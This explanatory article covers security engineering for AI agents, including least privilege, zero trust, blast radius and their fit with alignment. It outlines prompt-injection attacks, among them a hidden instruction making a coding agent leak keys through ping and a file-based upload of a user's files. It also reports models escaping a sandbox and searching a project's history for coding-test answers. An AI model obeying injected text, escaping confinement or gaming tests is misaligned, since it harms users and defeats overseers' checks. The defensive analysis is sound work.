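# Security engineering for AI deployment: least privilege, zero trust and damage containment alongside alignment

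## Security engineering terms and the AI agents they apply to

Security engineering for AI deployment is the work of limiting what an AI system can reach, what it can do there and how far the damage spreads when something goes wrong. Most of its methods come from two older fields, computer security and production engineering, which keeps large online services running. These methods matter more now that companies give language models access to databases, email, code execution and payments, where a mistake changes something outside the conversation. Alignment is the separate work of making the model itself behave as its developers and users intend. Both apply to AI agents, which are language models that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that their outputs become actions.

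### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it, often called a harness, and gives the model the name, purpose and required inputs of each tool. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in those inputs. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then outputs another call or writes its final answer. A task may take one round of this loop or several hundred, often with nobody reading the intermediate steps.

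Take an online shop whose agent handles complaints. It can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the refund then passes through these steps:

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the tool descriptions. At this point the shop can control which tools and which data the model sees at all.
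2. The model outputs a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount of 40 dollars. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text.
3. The harness reads the call. It can reject a tool that is missing from the agent's list, compare the order number with the customer's account, refuse an amount above a ceiling, or hold the call until an employee approves it.
4. The harness attaches a credential, a secret such as a key or token that proves identity and carries permissions, and sends the request over the network. The shop can issue a credential that permits refunds and nothing else, and can block traffic to every destination except the payment service.
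5. The payment service checks the credential and applies rules of its own, for instance that no refund may exceed what the customer paid.
6. The service moves the money, records the transaction and returns a result. The harness can inspect that result before the model reads it, and staff can use the record to find a wrong refund and reverse it.

Ordinary software carries out the third step and everything after it, and it can apply the same rules regardless of why the model made the request. A developer can also leave out all of these checks. The simplest harness runs whatever the model proposes, with the full credentials of the person who started the harness.

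### Five principles from 1975

The classic principles for such checks date from the era of time-sharing computers, which many people used at once. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that security has a negative goal, which is to prevent all unauthorised use. To prove that a system meets this goal, a designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, and offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also noted that the "intruder" in a shared system may be an otherwise legitimate user. An agent that goes wrong fits this description fairly well, because it already holds valid credentials. Five of the eight principles matter most for agents.

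**Least privilege** means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. For example, an agent that only answers questions about orders gets permission to read the order database but not to change it.

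**Complete mediation** means that the system checks authority on every access to every object. The system must therefore reliably identify the source of each request, and its designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed since. In the shop, the system checks the fiftieth refund of the day the same way it checks the first.

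A system with **fail-safe defaults** refuses any action that nobody has expressly permitted. When a developer adds a new tool to the harness, for example, the agent cannot call it until someone grants permission. The argument for these defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

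**Separation of privilege** means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, for access. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise the protected information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. The shop can apply the same principle by requiring both the agent's request and an employee's approval for refunds above 500 dollars.

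**Economy of mechanism** means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Users seldom try improper ways to gain access, so normal use does not reveal them, and someone has to inspect the protective code line by line. A refund limit written in twenty lines of code, which a reviewer can read in full, satisfies this principle better than one that depends on several programs and a paragraph of instructions to the model.

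A permission list can understate what a user can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, O'Hara, and a file. To find out whether O'Hara has any way to reach the file, one must check whether he is on its list of authorised users, whether he can change that list, and whether he can change who may change it. Similarly, an agent that can edit its own configuration effectively has any access it could grant itself, in addition to the access it was given.

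In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of information security, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Corporate networks of the period are an example of the neglect of complete mediation.

### Zero trust

Companies long protected their computers with a perimeter. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone inside could reach a great deal. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compared this arrangement to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to everything inside. It worked tolerably well while all employees sat in the company's own buildings, but laptops, phones and cloud services then moved both people and data outside the perimeter. The firewall had also never done much to stop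 an attacker who was already inside. Such an attacker can move from one compromised machine to others on the same network, which security engineers call lateral movement.

Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that in mid-December 2009 it had detected a targeted attack from China that led to the theft of its intellectual property. The attack, which became known as Operation Aurora, also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described the company's defences at the time as high walls with "wide internal access" for anyone who got past them, and presented BeyondCorp, the redesign that followed, as a response to the attack.

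BeyondCorp removed the privileged internal network and based access on the user and the device, regardless of location. Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer opening Google's code-review application. Whether the engineer is in a Google building or a coffee shop, the laptop presents a certificate that identifies it, and the engineer signs in with two forms of proof. On every request, an access control engine then confirms that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the device is company-managed and in good standing, and that the user and device each have a sufficient trust level. If any check fails, the engine denies the request.

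The change took years, partly because strict rules can stop legitimate work. Google's engineers installed software on employees' devices that at first only logged the traffic the new rules would have blocked. They turned on enforcement for devices where the rules would have allowed more than 99.99 per cent of traffic over thirty days, and users could switch back to logging if something broke.

In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) traced the idea of zero trust to earlier work by the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network location. They credited the term to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. This history complicates Walker's further claim that BeyondCorp "pioneered the concept of zero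 trust". Google added a detailed public account of a very large company making the change.

Zero trust, as the NIST document defines it, aims for accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The system checks each request against identity and policy, wherever it comes from. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, using the organisation's rules and information about the requester, the device and the circumstances. A policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision by opening, monitoring or closing the connection. In the refund example, the harness or a gateway in front of the payment service could act as the enforcement point and refer each call to a separate decision service.

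The location of an enforcement point matters a lot because the checks there cannot control what happens beyond it. Rose and colleagues gave the example of an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint into a boarding area and everyone there counts as trusted. They called such an area an implicit trust zone and advised making it as small as possible by moving the checks close to the resource. An agent's login at the start of a session resembles the airport checkpoint. If nothing examines the calls that follow, the whole session is an implicit trust zone.

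The underlying premise is called "assume breach". *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), pairs it with the motto "never trust, always verify" and treats all traffic, users, devices and infrastructure as suspect. Earlier guidance, announced in NSA (2021), was based on the assumption that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred". This assumption is a planning rule, not an estimate of how likely a breach is. A designer applying it to an agent supposes that the model will at some point request something harmful, then works out what would happen next.

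Rose and colleagues acknowledged that under zero trust, an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. For example, someone who takes over a human resources employee's account and computer may still be able to open the employee database. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no right to perform. They meant automated tools that administer networks, but the warning applies directly to an AI agent that reads email from strangers.

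*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes Google's proposed successor to BeyondCorp, which authorises individual actions on specific resources, for both people and AI agents, instead of granting access to a whole application. It covers requests made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The paper reports better detection of access abuse in early internal deployments but gives no figures.

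### Blast radius and production engineering

Blast radius is the total harm that can follow if one component fails or an attacker takes it over. Prevention will sometimes fail, so defenders need to know how much would then be within reach. In a book on building secure and reliable systems, Google engineers used the example of the Trojan Horse, which defenders could still have boxed in after letting it into the city. The blast radius of the shop's agent includes every refund its credential allows, every email it can send and every customer record it can read, whether or not it ever needs that access.

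Security engineers traditionally think about adversaries, while production engineers spend most of their time on faults such as a failed disk, a bug in a new release or a mistyped setting. Joyner, McCune and colleagues, in *Design for Recovery*, treated the two together because unintentional errors and malicious actions can both leave a system that people must restore to a stable and secure state. The two concerns can also conflict. Returning to an older release may fix a fault but reopen a security hole that the newer release had closed, and a hurried security fix may bring down the service.

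Production engineers try to limit how far failures spread and how long they last, as well as how many occur. *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) distinguishes containment in space from containment in time. A cell-based architecture contains failures in space by dividing a service into separate compartments, so that a fault in one does not spread to the rest. Rapid recovery contains them in time. The shop could apply both to its agent without knowing beforehand what will go wrong. It could give the agent a separate credential for each country, so that one bad session cannot affect customers elsewhere, and automatically suspend all refunds once the hourly total passes a set sum.

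### Alignment, prompt injection and three causes of harm

Alignment is work that aims to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Developers do this mainly through training, and test the results before and after release. In the refund example, alignment affects the second step, where the model produces a proposal, while access limits restrict the effects that proposal can have.

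Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, against its user's wishes. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. For example, a customer's complaint might include an instruction to refund every order from the past year, and the agent might obey.

A harmful action by an agent can have three causes:

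- **Honest error.** The model misreads 40.00 dollars as 4,000 and requests a refund of that size.
- **Manipulation by an outsider.** A customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the model requests 4,000 dollars because the instruction names that sum.
- **Pursuit of something the operator did not intend.** Training has rewarded the model for satisfied customers, and it requests 4,000 dollars because large refunds earn good ratings.

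The list resembles the accident, deception and breach of trust that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted their two keys to withstand, although they were writing about people and conventional programs. The categories can overlap in practice, since a successful manipulation usually also involves some misjudgement by the model. The payment service receives the same request in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them from the request alone. A ceiling of 100 dollars blocks the request in each case without anyone having to determine the cause first.

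What happens after the refusal depends on the cause. A model that misreads amounts will keep misreading them at roughly the same rate, and the ceiling will keep blocking the large refunds. An outsider who discovers the ceiling can get around it by asking for fifty refunds of 99 dollars. A model seeking good ratings could find the same method on its own.

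## Making a model behave well and limiting what it can do

A refund ceiling and better training can both save the online shop money, but they act on different quantities. The expected harm from an agent, meaning the average harm per task over a large number of tasks, is

**E[H] = Σ p(a) × h(a), summed over every action a in R**

The expected harm from an agent's task is the sum, over every action its tools and credentials allow, of the probability that the agent takes the action times the harm that results. Alignment lowers the probability of harmful actions. Access control removes actions from the sum by preventing the agent from carrying them out. Containment reduces the harm from the actions that remain, for instance by making a payment reversible.

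Suppose the agent mistakenly requests a 4,000-dollar refund once in every 10,000 complaints. This error costs the shop an average of 40 cents per complaint. Training that halves the error rate would reduce the cost to 20 cents. A payment delay that lets staff recover an average of three-quarters of the money would, without that training, reduce it from 40 cents to 10. A 100-dollar ceiling on refunds would block the request and eliminate this cost.

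A ceiling can save less than the term it removes, because the probabilities depend on what remains in R. If an outsider or a model seeking good ratings switches to many 99-dollar refunds, those refunds become more likely.

Actions can also do harm in combination. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A hidden instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. `ping` first looks up the machine's name, so a key placed in that name reached the attacker's server. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. The sum must therefore include reading the keys and then running `ping` as a separate action, and R was larger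 than the list of approved commands suggested.

For rare disasters, lowering p and shrinking R differ greatly in practice because R is much easier to check. Nobody knows the probability that an agent will delete a company's main database, and halving that probability would still leave it unknown. But an engineer can check whether the agent has a working delete command. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, advises companies that fear this outcome to remove the delete action from the agent's tool list. Clinton adds that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same resource by another route.

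### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. The EA Forum's reference pages define his term "capability control" as restricting what an AI can do, and the forum's *Motivation selection method* describes motivation selection as trying to influence what the AI wants to do.

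*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing minimises the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, and tripwires are hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Bostrom's motivation selection methods are direct specification of rules or goals; domesticity, which gives the system modest ambitions; indirect normativity, which gives it a procedure for working out what to value; and augmentation, which starts from a mind with acceptable motives and makes it more capable.

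Security engineering for agents mostly corresponds to boxing and tripwires. It leaves the model's capabilities unchanged and limits the effects its outputs can have, whereas stunting reduces the capabilities themselves. Incentive methods are an odd fit for capability control, since they work only if the developer knows something about the AI's goals.

Bostrom recognised that an AI must interact with the world to be useful, so no useful box is completely closed. The reading guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, while somebody less careful may release an unconstrained one. It compares these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps for a while but solves nothing by itself. It also allows that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as one that shares its developer's goals. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies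 (IEET) stresses Bostrom's view that developers must have either kind of method in place before superintelligence arrives, since afterwards it may be too late. The shop's problem is easier because its limits have to hold against the model it runs this year, and it can revise them before it installs the next one.

### Evidence, motives, model changes and missed harms

Developers gather evidence about alignment mainly by testing samples of behaviour. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, a model could therefore still fail on about 30 in 100,000 complaints. This bound assumes that the tests resemble what customers will send, and attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences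 that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Clinton, who is more optimistic about the trend, writes that success rates for prompt injection keep falling but have not reached zero.

A reviewer can read the code that enforces an access rule, such as the refund ceiling, and for some rules can prove that no input gets past it. Such a proof covers the rule as written, which may not be the rule the operator needed. Evidence that these rules would stop real attacks is mostly retrospective. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on agents and traces each to violations of established security principles, but nobody deployed the missing controls and repeated the attacks. A company can test containment with a drill in which staff restore a deleted database and time how long it takes.

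Alignment tries to change the model's motives, or whatever internal dispositions play that role, so its success depends on them. Access control does not depend on motives as long as the boundary holds. The same researchers treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, without assuming that it is or isn't well behaved. Containment depends partly on motives. A backup restores lost data whatever the agent was trying to do, provided the agent could not reach the backup, but staff will take longer to notice harm that the agent conceals.

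A new model can invalidate earlier alignment testing, so the developer has to test again, but the refund ceiling still works. Changing the model can also show that R was larger than the operator believed. This happened with an agent that Anthropic uses to help respond to production failures. The agent had read-only access to logs, access to the messaging service Slack, and the ability to draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4 with Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human had arrived, then used Slack to ask a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. The agent's Slack access had always allowed it to ask other agents for work, but the older model had never used it that way.

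Each approach also misses certain harms. Alignment does not stop someone from misusing a well-behaved model's output. Access control does not stop harmful uses of permitted actions, and containment comes too late for irreversible harm, such as the publication of customers' medical records.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that model behaviour is the wrong place to look for most safety. In their view, one usually cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it is deployed. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The text is an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse to write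 phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend relying mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

In the formula, h(a) depends on who uses the model's output and for what, not on the model itself. The same paragraph of text may be harmless when a marketing department uses it but do a great deal of harm when a fraudster does.

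Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also named exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and said they did not consider alignment useless. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Given the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, their position is closer to Cullen's than the two titles suggest.

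Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to misaligned AI in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, which leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing. They say people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing capable systems from gaining power, and rely on alignment to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit that power through least privilege, reversible actions and circuit breakers that halt operations when some measure passes a preset threshold.

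They also identify a case where the two approaches conflict. A model needs to know a lot about the user and the circumstances to judge whether a request is malicious, but giving it that information breaks least privilege and creates a store of personal data for attackers to steal. For example, a shop that gives its agent each customer's full history so that it can recognise fraud lowers p for one harm but adds another harm to R.

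Their confidence depends partly on the claim that organisations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. A system that took commands absurdly literally, they argue, would fail at that earlier stage. This protects people only if good behaviour in low-stakes settings predicts good behaviour in high-stakes ones.

### What high-reliability engineering requires

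That prediction is the difficulty that *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) raises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could do the work of the most capable people. Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions and wrote detailed specifications. Before working on AI safety, Byrnes was a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere.

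According to Byrnes, high-reliability engineering begins with knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will face, including deliberate attack. Engineers then need to understand the device well enough to predict how the whole will behave from the properties of its parts. They compare those predictions with measurements from many tests, because a mismatch means they have left something out. The solar instrument worked on its first flight into the sun's atmosphere, although nobody could test it there beforehand.

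Byrnes argues that an AGI does not meet the opening requirement. If an owner asked one to found and run an innovative company, nobody could write down what it should do on a given day, and much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. Yet he also thinks such systems will face situations that no safe test can reproduce, with no second attempt if they go wrong. He considers these engineering practices the minimum needed to get something right the first time, though he says he does not know how to apply them to an AGI.

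He argues that specifying what an AGI must not do would not be enough, because a capable system will find loopholes in the wording of any list and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will follow the intent. In the discussion below the post, he distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail almost every time in cold rain. He thinks language models are much better at repeating a task under familiar conditions than at coping with strange ones.

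The boundary around an agent meets Byrnes's requirements far better than the agent does. "No refund above 100 dollars" is a complete specification, and a programmer can understand every line of the ordinary code that enforces it. That code can still have loopholes, but the shop can find them by reading and testing it. Byrnes's requirement to know the operating conditions is harder to meet, because those conditions include the model itself. The boundary's designers need to know how determined and skilled an attack the model could mount, and for a much more capable model they may have little idea.

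### The argument for using both

The claim that alignment and access limits complement each other depends on several premises, which can fail separately:

1. Training will not reduce the probability of every harmful action to zero, or at least nobody can demonstrate that it has.
2. Much of the harm an agent can do requires a tool call, which ordinary software carries out.
3. That software can refuse or limit the call without knowing why the model made it. Together with premises 1 and 2, this means that limits reduce harm that alignment leaves behind.
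4. Any set of limits that leaves the agent useful also leaves it able to do some harm.
5. For the harmful actions that remain possible, the model's behaviour largely determines how often they occur. Alignment therefore reduces harm that the limits leave behind.
6. The two kinds of safeguard fail for at least partly different reasons, so that one often works when the other does not.
7. Effort and trust placed in one do not weaken the other by more than they gain.

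*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals, and the second is to use system-level measures, such as access control and monitoring, to prevent severe harm if the training fails.

### Four objections

People buy agents to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance, and narrow permissions make this harder. An Android developer can state which permissions an app needs when the user installs it, because the app does a fixed set of things, but the permissions an agent needs change with every request. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) favour strict limits but accept that fixed, hand-written policies quickly become inadequate and that people refuse or switch off controls that burden them too much.

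Zhang and colleagues propose a framework, AgentSandbox, that narrows access for each task. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each job, which receives only the data that job needs and then disappears. A temporary agent booking a trip to Paris might get the dates and budget but not the user's medical history. This shows that an agent can be useful across many tasks without having broad access during any one of them, but someone or something must still decide what each task needs. In AgentSandbox, that decision depends partly on prompts that the system refines automatically, backed by a fixed set of rules. They also assume that the user's own agent is benign, so their design addresses manipulation by outsiders but barely addresses misaligned models. Anthropic's incident agent illustrates a simpler compromise, with wide permission to read and very narrow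 permission to write.

A more serious difficulty is that much harm comes from permitted actions. If a customer asks whether a damaged lamp is safe to rewire, a wrong answer could injure them even though it is only text. A programming agent with permission to submit code can submit code with a subtle flaw. A persuasive agent may get a person to do something the agent itself has no permission to do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog essay, describes a system that takes a photograph as input and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That deployment cannot do much damage however intelligent its model is, but the same restriction prevents it from answering the customer's question about the lamp.

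This objection refutes the idea that limits could replace alignment. It is not a reason against using both, because premises 4 and 5 already assume it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly excludes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), false statements and deception inside the model from its scope. Containment helps with faulty code, since a company can test and review it before release and return to the previous version afterwards, though reviewers tend to miss subtle flaws. Where the product is advice, the company has to rely mostly on alignment.

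A model could also get past a limit that depends on human approval by persuading the approver. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say that controlling AI becomes much more tractable if this is right.

The third objection is that a sufficiently capable model can find flaws in the boundary. This happened in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, when agents running with reduced model-level safeguards bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a commentary, calls it more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, but the reduced safeguards make it hard to classify as one or the other.

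An escape needs both a flaw and an attempt to use it. Engineers can reduce flaws by keeping the enforcing code small, and alignment makes attempts rarer. More capable models also help defenders. According to Clinton, Anthropic's recent models have found serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser that years of human review had missed, so a company can use such models to look for flaws in its own boundary before an agent does. This reply becomes weaker as models improve, because defenders must find and repair the flaws first. More capable models also make premise 6 less certain, because a model that is both misaligned and very good at breaking into systems could defeat the training and the boundary at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The two safeguards become even less independent if models write the software that confines them. In July 2026, an internal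 agent system wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review, although a human still reviewed it before it took effect.

Finally, limits may create false confidence. A manager who trusts the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs, may install a less tested model or extend its permissions, and a company may decide that it can spend less on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that the primary defence against misalignment lies downstream of the model could encourage that decision. Conversely, a company that trusts its model's training may give the model an administrator's password. None of these works measures how often either happens. Setting credentials and training models mostly require different specialists, but they compete for money and for time before a release. A company can reduce the danger by recording which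 harms each limit does not cover and not counting the limit as protection against them. How much credit to give each safeguard when both are in place has to be measured for each deployment.

### The agent as an insider

Companies already have experience with people who hold valid access and may misuse it. Clinton applies that experience to AI agents, writing that an agent that drifts from its operator's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. The comparison points to the right controls, which are narrow permissions, monitoring and the ability to respond.

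Existing responses to insider incidents are also slow. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. If the shop's agent issued an unjustified 99-dollar refund every ten seconds for 67 days, the shop would lose about 57 million dollars.

"Indistinguishable" is accurate for a single request that the payment service receives, but too strong for the company as a whole. After the incident agent contacted its colleague on Slack, Anthropic's staff read the logs of its reasoning and saw that it had considered what to do in the absence of a human. No employer has such a record of an employee's thoughts, though these logs help only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what produced the action. An operator can also run the same test on an agent thousands of times before deploying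 it, and can suspend every session at once.

In other respects an agent is harder to manage than an employee. The threat of dismissal or prison restrains many people, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain a model in the same way. A sentence hidden in an email can redirect an agent within seconds, so that it uses its legitimate access to carry out an attacker's plan. Upgrading the model is like replacing the employee while leaving the account and its permissions in place. Dishonest employees usually act alone or in small groups, but a thousand sessions of one model share the same weaknesses, so the same message may work on all of them. Permission to refund 100 dollars at a time may be reasonable for one clerk but far too broad for a thousand copies of an agent.

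## Estimating how much damage an agent could do

Before the online shop can choose limits for its refund agent, it needs to know what the agent could do without them. The shop and its figures are invented. The agent reads 2,000 customer emails a day, can query 500,000 customer records and can issue refunds from an account that holds $3 million. If the shop set no refund ceiling, required no human approval and did not restrict whom the agent could email, one bad run could expose every record and empty the account.

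According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, training and safeguards have steadily made agents less likely to fail, but the damage an agent could do keeps growing as models gain abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Even rare failures add up at high volume. If one customer email in 100,000 set off a bad run, the shop would have about seven bad runs a year.

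### From a list of tools to a worst case

The estimate starts with an inventory and then follows the connections between the items on it:

1. List everything the agent reads, and mark whatever an outsider could write or alter. For the refund agent this means the emails, but also any delivery notes in the customer records, because customers type those themselves.
2. List the tools and every action each one allows. A connection to an email service may permit forwarding and deleting as well as sending.
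3. List the credentials and everything each one opens, whether or not a tool uses it. If the shop gave the agent the finance department's general key, that key may also open the payroll system.
4. List the systems and outside addresses the agent can contact, and what someone can do at each.
5. Follow the chains. One tool's output can become another tool's input, and the agent may be able to write something that another agent reads. Continue until no new system or action appears.
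6. Find the worst outcome at the end of any chain, and note whether anyone could reverse it.
7. Estimate how long the harm could continue before someone stopped it.

Following the chains means searching a graph. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that define the scope of an action's impact as every resource a user or program can reach in a permission graph. The search misses any connection that nobody has added to the graph.

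A list of the addresses an agent may contact can understate the damage it could do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could send traffic only to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to run. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission to use every function available there.

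### Four questions from Anthropic's security team

Clinton's guide, written for chief information security officers (CISOs), reduces much of this work to four questions that Anthropic asks about each proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages and public code.
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? Permission to write is a bigger concern than permission to read, and running code or contacting outside addresses adds more. Every action also happens under some identity, and the company needs to know whose.
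3. What is the blast radius if the agent is misaligned? Clinton's quick calculation multiplies scope by severity. Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly or an annoyance up to a data exposure or a true incident.
4. What can the company observe? Staff must be able to tell the agent's actions from a user's, and the records should arrive in the system where they already investigate security problems.

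Scope times severity gives a rough ranking, but a company can also estimate the damage in dollars. If each leaked record cost the shop 10 dollars in notices and compensation, leaking all 500,000 would cost 5 million dollars, which is more than the refund account holds.

Clinton gives Anthropic's answers for its incident-response agent. The shop's answers are very different.

| Question | Anthropic's incident-response agent | The invented refund agent |
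|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None; it reads internal logs and internal Slack messages | 2,000 customer emails a day |
| Actions | Reads widely; writes only new documents and Slack messages | Reads customer records, sends email, issues refunds |
| Blast radius | Mildly sensitive log lines posted in a restricted channel | Every customer record and 3 million dollars |
| Observability | All actions go to security monitoring, where anything odd would surface in minutes | Payment records that staff check each morning |

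Anthropic accepted the risk of its own agent based on these answers. Answering "none" to the first question is a strong claim. It depends on the logs and Slack being inside the company's trust boundary, so that a prompt injection would require an insider or a compromised account. Another company should check before giving the same answer, because production logs often contain text that outsiders typed, such as a username or a web address.

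Clinton also advises that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is "near zero" and the company should move quickly. This accounts for manipulation by outsiders but understates the overall risk, because an agent that reads only trusted material can still make mistakes or pursue something its operator did not intend. Anthropic's incident-response agent did something its operators had not foreseen, though it turned out to be harmless.

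### A new model with the same permissions

After the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, this agent used Slack to ask a coding agent for a fix, which exposed a gap in that assessment. Anthropic had correctly listed the permission to send Slack messages, but had considered it mainly as a way to leak log lines. It missed that a message can also get another agent to use its own tools.

The extra damage this made possible was small. According to Clinton, the new worst case is a code change, uploaded for review, that contains a line from the production logs. Human review kept the damage small, and it did not depend on assuming that the incident agent couldn't write code or find someone to write it. If Anthropic had relied on that assumption, the upgrade would have removed the protection without anybody changing a setting.

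Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions, and should not base those limits on what they think the current model can do. A damage estimate should therefore assume that the model will find every path its permissions leave open. Some of these estimates will be too high, which may lead a company to turn down a useful agent. Anthropic's experience still favours the assumption. Its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Some have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and others have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

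The estimate still leaves out undiscovered bugs in a sandbox, which do not appear on any list of permissions.

### Two harmless tools that leak data together

Suppose the shop reviews the agent's tools one at a time. The lookup tool can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, so the reviewer approves it. The email tool can write to anyone but cannot access customer data, so the reviewer approves it too. An agent with both tools can look up a customer's address and email it to a stranger without exceeding either tool's permissions.

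Let Reach(P) stand for all the outcomes an agent can bring about with a set of permissions P. For any two permissions a and b,

**Reach({a, b}) ⊇ Reach({a}) ∪ Reach({b})**

An agent with two permissions can do everything that each allows by itself, and possibly more. Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what the combination makes possible, such as a data leak. Checking combinations takes much longer, since ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the order of the calls adds further cases.

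OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing combinations of tools as well as single tools, including access to sensitive data paired with the ability to send messages outside the company, and a command line paired with unrestricted network access. Checks made while the agent is running can also miss dangerous combinations. A policy decision point that examines each call separately will allow a lookup of sensitive data and then an email to an outsider, unless it also has a record of what the agent has already read.

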